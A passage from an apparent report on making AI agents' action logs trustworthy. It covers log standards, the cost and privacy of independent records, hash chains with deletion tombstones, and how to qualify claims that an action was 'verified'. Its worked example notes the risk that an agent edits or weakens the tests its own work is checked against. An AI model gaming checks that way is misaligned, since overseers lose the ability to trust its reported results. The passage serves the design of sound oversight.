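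ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on logging by AI systems, could fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. A common format would make logs easier to compare, but it would keep observed and relayed claims apart only if it also required log writers to record how they knew each claim.

### Cost and privacy

The small delays in Dai and colleagues' tests suggest that the computing needed for independent records costs little. The larger expense is probably running a separate service and paying people to investigate when two accounts disagree.

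It makes sense to put more effort into evidence when the stakes are higher. Kühlewind and Birkholz let an operator use attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, depending on how strong the auditors need the evidence to be. It is clearly worth having the build service rerun the tests before the login repair goes live, but not worth keeping a complete second record of every spelling correction.

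Privacy is a harder problem, because a second record often means that another party holds a copy of the user's prompts, files and messages. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the identifiers that link an agent's records across services also let those services link a user's activities. Even if a public log entry contains only a hash, it reveals when an interaction took place. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them.

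Sharif's log stores only hashes of the raw inputs and outputs, so a reader can't see "12 passed" and has to get the test output from somewhere else. Hashing also gives little protection when there are only a few likely values, because anyone can compute the hashes of "passed" and "failed" and see which one matches. Toraman's format allows a keyed hash for an action's parameters, which mixes in a secret key so that outsiders can't test their guesses.

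The right to have personal data erased also conflicts with hash chains, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone" containing the reason for the deletion and the original entry's hash, so that checking software can accept the break. The deletion remains visible, but an operator could falsely cite privacy to remove an embarrassing entry. The tombstone can limit the damage by keeping the label that gives the entry's writer and kind, as long as these are not personal data.

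In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend giving different people different views of the same action record. A developer may need the full sequence of commands. A customer whose account was broken into needs to know which action affected them, on what authority, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. All the views should share an identifier, so that the customer's version stays linked to the event it describes.

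### When full independence is impossible

A small company may have no outside party to check its agent. Even a separate checker often depends on the same information as the agent. Another model may read the same incomplete log, and a human reviewer may receive only the agent's summary.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see what a reader could learn from them. The tools that an agent used were clear in 40 documents, and its monitoring or traces in 37. Only 4 documents made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent, and another 36 made it partly clear. Shi and DiFranzo did not automatically count a second call to the same model as independent. One researcher coded the documents, which were chosen for their detail, so the figures don't measure how common independent checks are in practice. Some of the systems may have had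 controls that their makers never described.

Their proposal is that nobody should use "verified" on its own. The word should always come with the validator, the evidence it used, its separation from the party that acted, and what happens if the check fails. Where full independence is impossible, the record should state the shared assumptions and the risk that remains. For the login repair, this might look as follows:

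| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Validator | The build service, which another company runs |
| Evidence | Its own run of the test suite on version 7c1e |
| Separation from the agent | Separate machines and a signing key that the agent cannot use |
| If the check fails | The release stops |
| Shared assumptions | The tests come from the repository, where the agent can edit them |
| Remaining risk | The agent may have weakened or removed a test |

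"Verified by an outside build service" would leave out the information in the last two rows, though it would be true here and sound reassuring. Given those rows, an easy improvement would be to keep a copy of the tests where the agent can't change them and have the build service use that copy.

A company without an outside build service can fill in the same table. Its entry for separation might be "same company and same administrator, different machine". That is weaker evidence, but a customer can use it to judge how far to trust the result, and an auditor has a definite statement to check.
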